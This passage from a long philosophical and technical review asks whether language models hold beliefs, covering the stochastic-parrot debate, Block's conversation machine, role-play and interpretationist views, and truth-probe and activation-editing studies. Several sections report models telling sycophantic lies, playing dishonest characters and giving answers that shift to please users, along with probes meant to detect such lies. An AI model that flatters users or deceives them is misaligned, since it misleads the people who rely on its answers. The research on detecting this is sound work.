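So far this is a claim about the model's task, but Shanahan then claims that nothing in the trained network's inner workings can respond to whether the text it predicts is true. This does not follow, because writers of encyclopedias and news reports mostly try to state facts, so training could favour a network that distinguishes true statements from false ones, although no one designed it to. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024) make a related point in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. On the most reductive description, a model only does linear algebra and is not even a next-token predictor. They think "next-token predictor" is still correct, because training optimised the model to predict the next token. But they argue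 that if we accept one higher-level description on such grounds, we have reason to accept others.

Shanahan anticipated part of this reply. He allows that training may produce complex mechanisms, and that a model stores knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does. But in his view a model cannot check its words against the world or against what other people say, and he will not attribute belief in the full sense to anything that can't. On this reading, even a probe that perfectly separated true statements from false ones would not refute him.

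Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, largely confirms the reading. He rejects the view that a model is "just" a next-token predictor and says his concern is the proper use of words. He suggests that people first learned to talk about belief in situations where someone finds something out, for example by walking over to a pot to see whether it is full of water. A simple chatbot cannot check things this way, but a system that takes images, retrieves web pages or controls a robot comes closer, and the word "belief" needs fewer caveats with each step. The word therefore already needs fewer caveats for agents that search the web and run code than for a simple chatbot.

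In 2024 the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made the blunter charge that ChatGPT produces bullshit. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* summarises their argument before questioning it. They borrow Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who tries to hide the truth, and a bullshitter, who does not care what the truth is. Bullshit is "soft" if the speaker is merely indifferent to the truth, and "hard" if the speaker also tries to mislead people about what he is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to tell the truth, and if it does have intentions, they reflect the fact that it was designed to produce convincing text rather than accurate text. ChatGPT differs from other things that are indifferent to truth, such as rocks, because it produces sentences that look like assertions.

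The second half of this argument depends on how developers train the system. Pretraining rewards likely text, so where a myth is more common than its correction, a model does better by predicting the myth. Post-training on human ratings rewards approval. Shanahan describes the result as the same model of human language, slightly skewed towards words that raters like. But developers also reward answers that a program has verified, such as working code, and this training selects for correct answers. It applies much less to history or politics, where a program can rarely check the answer.

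A bullshitter may know the facts and ignore them, and the same could be true of a network. So finding an internal truth signal would not refute the charge that models are indifferent to truth, and the charge gives no reason to expect that researchers won't find one. It would be more relevant to find out whether such a signal affects what the model says.

### No lasting state

Shanahan holds that something counts as a belief about the world only if its holder can update it appropriately in light of evidence. This leads to the objection that a model seems to have nowhere to store beliefs, if beliefs must both last and be able to change. Its weights are fixed during use, and the activations that do change are temporary.

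The usual reply is that revision within a conversation is enough. If a user says that the key is now in the pocket, not the drawer, the model's later answers can change to match. Models also pick up new patterns from a prompt. In an example from *Large Language Models*, Shanahan's overview of his work, the prompt pairs "brink, brank" with "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" with "spluffy", and the most likely continuation after "crick, crack" is "cruck". Shanahan writes that he would not have anticipated this ability from training on next-word prediction, but he still describes it as pattern completion. That may be right, but the model has to use evidence it has just received to complete the pattern.

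Shanahan also considers a system that regularly consults a source such as Wikipedia and edits its language model's weights to keep the model's facts accurate. He finds talk of belief more compelling here, but applies it to the whole system, not to the language model within it.

A harder problem is deciding which state is the model's own. Suppose one conversation leads a model to place New Orleans in Texas, while another leads it to place the city in Louisiana. Both states come from the same weights. If a prompt can produce either state equally easily, the model has no view about New Orleans, only a tendency to follow the text. If it takes a lot of text to produce the Texas state, and the model soon returns to Louisiana, the weights hold something like a standing view, even though no activation carries over between conversations. Only measurements across many contexts can distinguish these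 cases.

### Good behaviour without reasoning

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could hold a conversation without any intelligence. Its programmers write out every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When a tester types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the tester types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine could pass any one-hour test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

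Block concludes that sensible behaviour is not sufficient for intelligence, and that how a system produces the behaviour also matters. Ben-Yami disagrees in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, rather than its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

Language models are not machines of this kind, because the list would be far too long. Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, that makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A model that responds sensibly to new conversations must therefore work out its replies in a way that needs less storage. This does not affect Block's argument, which needs only a logically possible machine. But he also suggested a hybrid that stores fewer conversations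 "plus a bag of tricks", and thought that programmers might find many tricks that save memory without making the machine any smarter.

A more serious possibility is that a language model is a bag of tricks. It might answer well by using a very large number of narrow rules, or heuristics, that work on common inputs without amounting to inference. Bender and Koller cite evidence of this from BERT, an older Google model that learned to fill in missing words. Researchers found that BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by how much the two overlap. Such a rule correctly accepts the step from "The judge and the lawyer left" to "The lawyer left", but it also wrongly accepts the step from "The judge thanked the lawyer" to "The lawyer thanked the judge". On sentences designed to defeat these rules, BERT scored significantly below chance, which suggests that it was consistently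 following a bad rule rather than guessing. On a separate test of argument comprehension, BERT's score fell to chance when researchers added versions of the original examples with one part negated.

Researchers have reported similar findings for much stronger models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research by Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute on reasoning models, which write out long chains of text before they answer. The models did very well on carefully designed visual puzzles but could solve them with surface-level shortcuts. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University proposes that such models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

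The best reply is that narrow rules should fail on new problems, yet models now solve problems that no one had solved before. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The model cannot have looked up the answer, but it could have found it by combining a huge number of learned techniques. It is unclear at what point that would count as reasoning. Kambhampati disputes the usual explanations of the result, but not the result itself.

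Block says his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admits he cannot say much more about what that richness is. Shanahan offers a clearer standard. We can trust a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules, because the causal structure of its computation mirrors the structure of the inference. To trust a language model's arguments in the same way, we would have to reverse engineer it and find a mechanism that also mirrors the inference. Experiments inside the network can therefore test this objection, though they provide little evidence about accountability.

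### How critics and defenders put it in 2026

Some of the people most associated with the parrot phrase have since clarified or narrowed it. Salvaggio (2026), an artist and critic of AI, notes in a close reading of the original passage that Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell both published updates in 2026. Mitchell applies the phrase to language models but not to the AI systems that companies build around them. She also says that models are not designed to play text back verbatim. In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (2026), Bender responds to the common report that she calls models "just" stochastic parrots by pointing out that "just" implies a scale or ranking. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she goes further and argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. Salvaggio has moved away from the parrot comparison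 for systems of agents, which he prefers to call "stochastic flocks" in *on flocks* (2026).

Defenders put more weight on training. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) says that next-token prediction is only one stage in making a model, and that models trained only this way are nothing like today's. The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora made a similar argument in a talk reported in Skuse's *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away*. He thinks people should have dropped the parrot view when GPT-4 arrived, because newer models go through several stages of training, learn partly from AI-generated text, and can improve by practising on problems and learning from their correct answers.

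These replies work well against Bender and Koller, whose argument covers only systems trained to predict strings. They are weaker against the other objections. After post-training, a model's weights are still fixed while it is in use, and reinforcement learning could reward a shortcut as easily as an inference if both lead to the right answer. Kambhampati considers reasoning models to be language models with more specific training and "no extra magic".

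Quanta Magazine found that no one denies the results. The researchers it interviewed acknowledged that failures seen in small, open models may not carry over to the newest ones, whose inner workings are trade secrets. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons "like a human would", and dismisses some of the best-known negative findings as the result of a training quirk in obsolete models. He would rather discuss what models can do than how they do it. Melanie Mitchell thinks the mechanism matters for trust, particularly in fields where answers are hard to check.

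## Intermediate views and tests for belief

Several philosophers reject the parrot comparison but still doubt that language models believe anything. They accept that models have informative internal states or behave predictably, and ask what more belief would require. They disagree mainly about whether a belief is a state inside a system or a pattern in its behaviour.

### Four standards for an internal state

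Economists can learn about people's beliefs from bets. Someone who would rather receive a dollar if P is true than if Q is true presumably thinks P more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works for a language model, which cannot receive the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which they cannot do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that helps determine the output.

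Suppose a probe turns a model's activations into a probability that a sentence is true. Here are invented readings from three such probes:

| Probe | "Paris is in France" | "Paris is not in France" | "Paris is in France and Proust was French" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and coherent | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Coherent but inaccurate | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Incoherent | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

**Accuracy** means that the tag is mostly right about things the model has had every chance to learn. True beliefs should help explain why a model performs well, and a tag that marks "Paris is in France" as false would not help explain that. Researchers can only test accuracy on settled facts, not on contested claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". On settled facts, however, truth tends to coincide with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

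**Coherence** means that the readings roughly obey logic and probability theory. The readings for a sentence and its negation should add up to 1, and a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts. The third probe breaks both rules. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference either. One can test coherence without knowing the facts: no one knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Coherence alone proves little, because a tag for what most Westerners believe might pass as well. (Early truth probes failed on negated sentences, a result that the next section examines.)

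**Uniformity** means that the same way of reading the tag works on every subject. Suppose the first probe gives 0.03 for "Seven is larger than two", 0.97 for its negation and 0.05 for "Seven is larger than two and nine is larger than four". The probe fails because the model still separates truth from falsehood about numbers, but in the opposite direction. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and what satisfies it depends on the available methods. For example, probes for compound sentences work better at later layers, perhaps because the model evaluates the parts first. A method that accounted for this difference between layers might find a uniform tag that a simple probe misses.

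**Use** means that the tag affects what the model writes, which researchers can test by editing activations. Suppose an edit makes the tags for "Paris is in France" and the conjunction read as false, and the tag for the negation read as true. If the model still recommends a French phrasebook for a trip to Paris, the tag probably plays no part in that answer. Herrmann and Levinstein give a similar example, in which a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain rather than a newspaper or an apple. If an edit towards "umbrellas do not keep people dry" makes the model recommend the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the tag. Other cases are harder to interpret because behaviour also depends on aims, and true beliefs are as useful for lying as for speaking honestly.

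The four standards apply to a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also last, although they suggest that some should survive new information within a conversation. A tag could meet all of them and still flip under mild pressure from a user, so anyone who thinks beliefs must last needs a further test.

### Representation without settled goals

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, split the title question into whether models represent the world and whether they are disposed to act in ways that beliefs and desires explain. They conclude that models do represent the world, but leave the question about action open.

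Philosophers have rival theories of what makes an internal state a representation. Instead of choosing one, Goldstein and Levinstein take a condition from each and argue that models meet all five:

- **Information.** The state must carry information about something, as smoke does about fire. Successful probes are the evidence for this.
- **Causal power.** The state must affect behaviour. Researchers trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the contents of each square from its activations, and editing them changed the moves it predicted.
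- **Reasoning.** The states must interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. A network trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, first memorised its examples and later developed a general method.
- **Structure.** Relations among the states must mirror relations among the things they represent. After a few examples that matched names for reds to numerical colour codes, the text-only model GPT-3 could match names for blues as well.
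- **Selection.** The state must have the function of tracking what it represents. Toads have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because such states helped their ancestors catch flies. Training likewise keeps the weights that reduce the loss.

The selection condition is the most doubtful. Goldstein and Levinstein reasonably consider it unimportant that training, unlike evolution, does not work on random mutations. A better objection, which Millière and Buckner discuss, is that next-token prediction may select states only for tracking text. They also report the reply that post-training supplies the missing function because it rewards factual accuracy. This reply oddly implies that an assistant's activations could represent the world while nearly identical activations in its base model did not.

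A system could also meet the five conditions without having beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein note that the conditions are partly a matter of degree, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them. They think language models meet them to a much higher degree.

They are unsure about action. A chatbot can only produce text, but they see no reason why a person limited to text could not have beliefs and desires. Coding agents provide stronger evidence than chat because these agents divide a task into parts, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. However, users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memory of the last unless software supplies saved notes, and post-training seems to produce shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt.

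Their greatest worry is instability, because a small change in wording can change what a model does. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so the one playing chess has no interest in poetry. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers, in which case contradictions are a sign of lying rather than of missing beliefs. The lying hypothesis is easier to test, because if it is right, an internal truth signal should stay the same while the answers change. The separate-agents hypothesis risks explaining too much, since adding another agent can account for any inconsistency.

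Goldstein and Levinstein mention moral status only briefly. On one account, harm depends on whether someone's desires are satisfied, so it matters whether models have desires. They add that consciousness may also be necessary.

### Characters that a model plays

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, attribute a chatbot's assertions to a character that the model plays. Before the conversation, the software inserts a hidden text that describes a helpful assistant and often includes sample dialogue. The model continues this script in a way that suits the part. The character may have beliefs as a character in a play does, but on this view the model has none of its own.

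Shanahan and colleagues think a model is more like an improviser, who keeps many characters open and narrows them down as the dialogue continues, than an actor, who usually knows the part in advance. Their example is a game of 20 questions in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and requests the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits its replies. If the user regenerates that answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, so it had never settled on one. An agent that wrote the object in a hidden note at the start would not have this problem.

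The view also distinguishes kinds of false statement. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and its answer names France as the champions. Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as playing an honest character who believes what a well-informed person would have believed in 2018. They propose checking this by regenerating the answer many times. If the meaning varies widely, the answer is made up, but if it stays the same, the character is probably speaking in good faith from wrong information in the model's weights.

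A deceptive character might also give consistent answers in one context, but its story should change with the listener. For example, a dishonest car dealer might have one customer who knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another who knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer has to lie to each about a different fact, so a tester who plays both customers can expose the lies.

In the test for good faith, the role explains why the character tries to be accurate, but not why it names France. The choice of France depends on information in the weights, and the model might use the same information for honest and dishonest characters. If so, this information could meet the standards of accuracy and use even though every assertion belongs to a character. The disagreement would then be mostly about whether to call this information belief.

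Shanahan and colleagues discuss only base models and say it is unclear how well the role-play description applies after post-training. Shanahan later narrows the gap between playing a role and being authentic. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes a limited setting where the two differ little with respect to belief, and suggests that a longer life and persistent memory might eventually justify talk of desires and selfhood.

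### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Other philosophers define belief by a person's dispositions rather than by an internal tag. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to tend to act and react as extraverts do, whatever brain mechanism is responsible. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them and to think less of the taste of a friend who does. He argues that we care about people's beliefs because we care what they would do, feel and infer, not because we care about their internal architecture.

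Schwitzgebel includes conscious experiences in the pattern, so a system with none could be at best a borderline believer. Because he expects disputes about machine consciousness to last a long time, he proposes the term "belief*" for the rest of the pattern. A language model could have the belief* that Paris is the capital of France without anyone having to decide whether it is conscious.

Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. An interpreter has to attribute the two together, because carrying an umbrella is a sign of expecting rain only in someone who wants to stay dry. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of an artificial agent that organises a Valentine's Day party. Without the goal of holding the party, the agent's many conversations during the day would have little in common.

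Millière and Buckner describe a particularly strong view, from Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, that we have good reason to attribute beliefs and intentions to chatbots. On this view, people mean it literally when they say that chatbots answer questions, and answering a question presupposes both. This argument is unlikely to persuade sceptics, who think ordinary talk misleads us about machines. Block's conversation machine is also a problem for purely behavioural accounts, which seem to imply that a sufficiently large list of replies could have beliefs.

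### One number behind sixteen answers

One test of interpretationism is whether an attributed belief predicts new behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tried this on nine models. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and social science experiments with two possible outcomes.

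For each case they asked 16 separate questions, three about probability and 13 that called for a decision. Some of the decisions were equivalent. A bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it does not is worth taking when 2p > 1 − p, or when the probability p is above one third. The same threshold applies if missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Smolin and Wilder then assumed that one hidden number, z, lay behind all 16 answers. For the decisions, their formula was:

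log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z, with b > 0

The constants a and b depend on the question, while z depends on the case. The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes with a score of 0.8 to 0.95 on a scale like AUROC. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference. For the best models, the predictions also carried over to new areas and new ways of posing the decision.

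Wording affected the weaker models more. They often needed a higher probability before acting when the question was about a bet, but this effect had largely disappeared in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra. In the best models, one stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that a model's stated confidence is unreliable, partly because text generation is random, but that randomness did little harm in these tasks.

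The results reduce the worry about instability, at least for capable models making one-off decisions. They do not show that the models' estimates are accurate, since forecasts can be consistent but wrong. They also fit the role-play view, because a convincing expert character would bet in line with its own forecasts. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs.

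### Whose belief it would be

In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the passages. The same model can therefore give noticeably different estimates from the same evidence in different conversations.

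A related question is who or what would hold a belief. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", terms that leave open whether the beliefs are real. He ties each agent to the memory of a conversation, not to the model as a whole. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) also defends a view on which the candidate believer is a running instance, because attention connects its states from one token to the next. The paper considers two alternatives based on personas, one in which the persona exists within an instance and one in which it belongs to the model.

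Jonathan Birch doubts that there is any such entity, since several models may take turns producing one character in a single conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against his conclusion that characters are only projections in the user's mind. If beliefs belong to conversations, they end when the conversation does, so a lasting belief would have to belong to the model or to a persona the model reliably produces.

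### What each view counts as evidence

| View | Evidence for belief | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Belief as an internal tag | One probe works across subjects and negations, and edits change the answers | The probe fails on new subjects, or edits have no effect |
| Representation plus action | Internal states guide plans that survive changes of wording | Goals shift with the prompt |
| Role-play | Repeated answers agree, which suggests a sincere character but not a model with beliefs | Repeated answers differ widely |
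| Interpretationism | Attributed beliefs and desires predict new behaviour | Equivalent questions get conflicting answers |
| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | The right behaviour and inferences occur together with the right experiences | The pattern breaks down, or the system has no experiences |

These views can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model bets consistently in every area, but researchers find no truth signal in its activations. An interpretationist could still attribute beliefs to it, while someone looking for an internal tag would have to keep searching or conclude that the model tracks truth piecemeal. Now suppose that a probe finds an excellent truth signal and edits to it change the model's answers, but the model's goals change with every prompt. The tag would meet the four standards, but an interpretationist would have little reason to attribute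 stable beliefs to the model.

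## Do models carry a signal for truth?

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues found a direction in the activations of language models that separated true answers from false ones, without using labels to find it. They gave a model two copies of each statement, one followed by "True" and the other by "False", and looked for a direction along which the two copies had opposite values. A year later, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 labelled statements in six subject areas, including animals, cities and inventions, and tested each probe on an area it had not been trained on. The probes did well, which suggested that models represent truth in much the same way across subjects.

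In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights. Depending on the layer, the new probes correctly classified 81 to 83 percent of a set of scientific facts. On negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was only 37 to 41 percent. Probes also trained on the original facts and on 550 negated claims about companies reached 53 to 60 percent on these sentences.

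Guessing would be right about half the time, so 37 percent accuracy on negated sentences means the probe was picking up a signal that tends to give the wrong answer for them. That signal may be how closely the words are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, so a probe for association would label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, and would be wrong about the second.

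In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built sets of very simple statements to distinguish truth from association and likely wording. The statements concern the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, with negated or reversed versions of each. For plain city statements, truth correlates strongly with the probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model gives the sentence (r = 0.85). For negated ones, the correlation is −0.63, because the model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on sets with negative correlations like this one. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly classified over 95 percent of the statements about Spanish words.

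This is good evidence for a signal more abstract than topic or wording, at least in models of that size. The signal seems to develop with scale. In the model with 13 billion weights, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, while the model with 70 billion had one direction for both.

### Making a model treat a false statement as true

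Marks and Tegmark also tested whether models use the signal. They subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones:

θ = mean(h for true statements) − mean(h for false statements)

The model then had to label a statement about a Spanish word "TRUE" or "FALSE". If the statement was false, the researchers added θ to the activations at its last word and full stop. They measured the result with D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE":

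effect = (D after the edit − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

Suppose D averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the edit raises the −0.6 to 0.5. The effect is then 1.1 / 1.4, or about 0.79. An effect of 0 means the edit did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model now labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones.

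When θ came from plain and negated city statements, the effect in the 13-billion-weight model was 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. Logistic regression, a more common way to train a probe, found a direction in the same data that classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but editing along it had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52. Two probes with similar accuracy can find directions that the model relies on to very different degrees.

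The control direction, which separates likely from unlikely text, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, although it is a poor guide to truth on many of the other sets. Truth and likelihood are strongly correlated among the Spanish statements (r = 0.95), so these edits cannot cleanly separate the effect of truth from that of plausibility.

### Why training might produce a truth direction

Pretraining does not train a model to label statements as true or false, so a truth direction needs an explanation. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that makes the hidden-cause argument precise for truth. If false claims cluster, a page that contains one is likely to contain more. After a sentence that calls the moon landing a hoax, for example, a claim that the earth is flat becomes more likely, and a model that kept predicting correct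 facts would predict the rest of the page less accurately.

As evidence that false claims cluster, the researchers used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked 2.1 percent of the events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict, so if one event is false, the probability that another is false rises from about 2 percent to about 4 percent. This is weak support because the increase is small and the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as "false", so the figures provide little evidence of how often falsehoods in the ordinary sense appear together.

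Ravfogel and colleagues then designed an artificial world in which the clustering is perfect. Each text has four tokens: a subject x, its attribute y, another subject x′ and its attribute y′. If the attributes are capitals, "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo" is a true text. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the generator draws both at random from A possible attributes, where A is so large that a random draw is almost never correct. How much does a model that has memorised the correct attributes gain by checking the first claim before it predicts the last token?

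A model that ignores the first claim should give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and each of the others about (1 − ρ)/A. Its average loss on the last token is:

ρ × (−log ρ) + (1 − ρ) × (log A − log(1 − ρ))

A model that checks the first claim knows which kind of text it is reading. In a true text it predicts the last token with certainty, at no loss. In a false text it can only guess among A attributes, at a loss of log A. Its average loss is therefore:

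(1 − ρ) × log A

Subtracting the second loss from the first removes the terms with log A and leaves the gain:

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This quantity is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain the answer to a yes-or-no question is. The gain from checking is 1 bit when half of the texts are true, 0.72 bits when 80 percent are, 0.08 bits when 99 percent are, and zero when all are.

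### How a small transformer tells true from false

The simplest network in the study has one layer, one attention head and no MLP. At x′, the attention head adds together contributions from x and y, and training gives these contributions a particular form. The subject subtracts its own vector and adds that of the attribute that belongs to it. The attribute adds the vector of the subject that it belongs to and subtracts its own. For "France, Paris", everything cancels:

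(−France + Paris) + (France − Paris) = 0

For "France, Rome", four terms remain:

(−France + Paris) + (Italy − Rome)

In practice the terms have different weights, so a true claim leaves a short vector rather than none. Normalisation then rescales every vector to a standard length. After a true claim, the vector contains little besides the network's prediction for x′, so rescaling magnifies that prediction and makes the network confident. After a false claim, the leftover terms make up much of the vector's length, so the prediction stays weak. A linear probe can separate true from false texts after normalisation but not before.

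Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a version in which all the weights could change, with 512 subjects and ρ set to 0.99. It learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches of training texts, the network had memorised the correct attributes, and it predicted them with near certainty even after a false first claim. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, a probe suddenly began to separate true from false, and at about the same time the network became less confident in the correct attribute after a false claim. This order makes sense because the network cannot check a claim until it has learned the correct attribute. Checking also improves prediction only slightly, by 0.08 bits per text. Raising ρ delayed the second phase further, and with only true texts the second phase never occurred.

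Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences went through the same two phases. The researchers also tested one prediction on Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text. The correct answer to a question about someone's language was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a multiple of the average difference between activations for true and false sentences at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences. This fits the theory, although a model could also continue a pattern of wrong answers without checking any of them.

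In this work, a claim counts as true if it gives the attribute that most often accompanies its subject in the training data, and the artificial world contains no other facts. If most texts about bats said that they are blind, "Bats are blind" would be grouped with the true claims. Marks and Tegmark's controls for likely wording do not rule out the same result in real models, because a sentence like "Paris is not in Spain" is unusual but still agrees with what texts usually say about Paris. They accept that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

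The theory also does not explain why a single direction should work for statements about both cities and Spanish words, because the network in each experiment learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work.

### Why early layers reverse negated sentences

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using plain statements about where cities are. From layer 4 onwards, the probes classified new statements of this kind almost perfectly. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they separated true from false but ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers, where probes trained on the same data worked on both kinds of statement.

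An idea from Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) helps to explain this. Suppose that an activation contains two components related to truth:

h ≈ τ g + τ π p + everything else

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while π is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g marks truth in general, and p marks it with a sign that flips under negation. For plain statements, true and false differ along g + p, so a probe trained on them learns that direction. For negated statements, they differ along g − p. Whether the probe still works depends on how far the two directions agree:

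(g + p)·(g − p) = ‖g‖² − ‖p‖²

If p is longer than g, the result is negative and the probe gives reversed answers. Poulis and colleagues found that p accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variance at layer 7, compared with about 10 percent for g. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33 percent, and g dominated in later layers.

The same reversal appears in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports that a direction fitted to plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A direction fitted to both kinds reached 0.954 on the negated ones. Much of the early failure therefore seems to come from training probes on one sentence form, as the critics suspected, while the models had a signal that covers both forms. This may not be the whole explanation, since Levinstein and Herrmann read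 activations from late layers, where the reversal should have disappeared.

### Five kinds of truth, and answers that please the user

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compares five kinds of statement that differ in what makes them true: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and moral judgements. The experiments mostly used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. For instance, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

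The fiction result suggests that such probes detect something closer to whether an informed writer would make a statement in that context than to whether it is true of the actual world. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true in the data, although Frodo never existed. Shanahan used Frodo to argue that a model produces facts and fiction in the same way, and the probe results do little to contradict him.

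The probes failed on two kinds of lie. To test the first, sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. They then repeated each question with a short biography of an expert, such as a physics professor, who states an answer. In 8.5 percent of cases the model changed its answer to agree with the expert, and the researchers counted these as lies. They paired each one with a version in which the expert stated the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both versions, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting agreement. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55.

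One explanation is that the model still marks its new answer as false, but in a way that the probes miss. It is also possible that the model did not lie. Someone who hears a confident professor disagree may sincerely change their mind, and the activations for a revised answer would then look like those for any other answer the model accepts. A truth probe should score about 0.5 in that case. The model also switched less often when it had been confident in its original answer, which fits either explanation. The idea that contradictory answers are lies, with an unchanged truth signal underneath, gets no support from these probes. (How the signal changes over a longer conversation is a separate question, taken up in the next section.)

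For the other kind of lie, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies. A probe that followed literal truth should give reversed answers and score near 0. The score was again about 0.55, which suggests that the instruction disturbed the signal itself.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the data, including both kinds of lie, and it did about as well on each set as the best specialised probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists, alongside others that cover only some kinds of truth. But combining specific directions can easily produce a general one, and Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that a universal direction may be only such a combination. Suppose that one direction separates true from false statements about definitions and stays nearly constant for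 sycophantic answers, while another does the opposite. Their sum separates true from false in both sets even if the model treats the two as unrelated.

They also found a measure that predicts almost perfectly how well a probe will transfer (R² = 0.98). It compares two probe directions, w and v, using the covariance matrix Σ of the activations in the test data:

similarity = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv)

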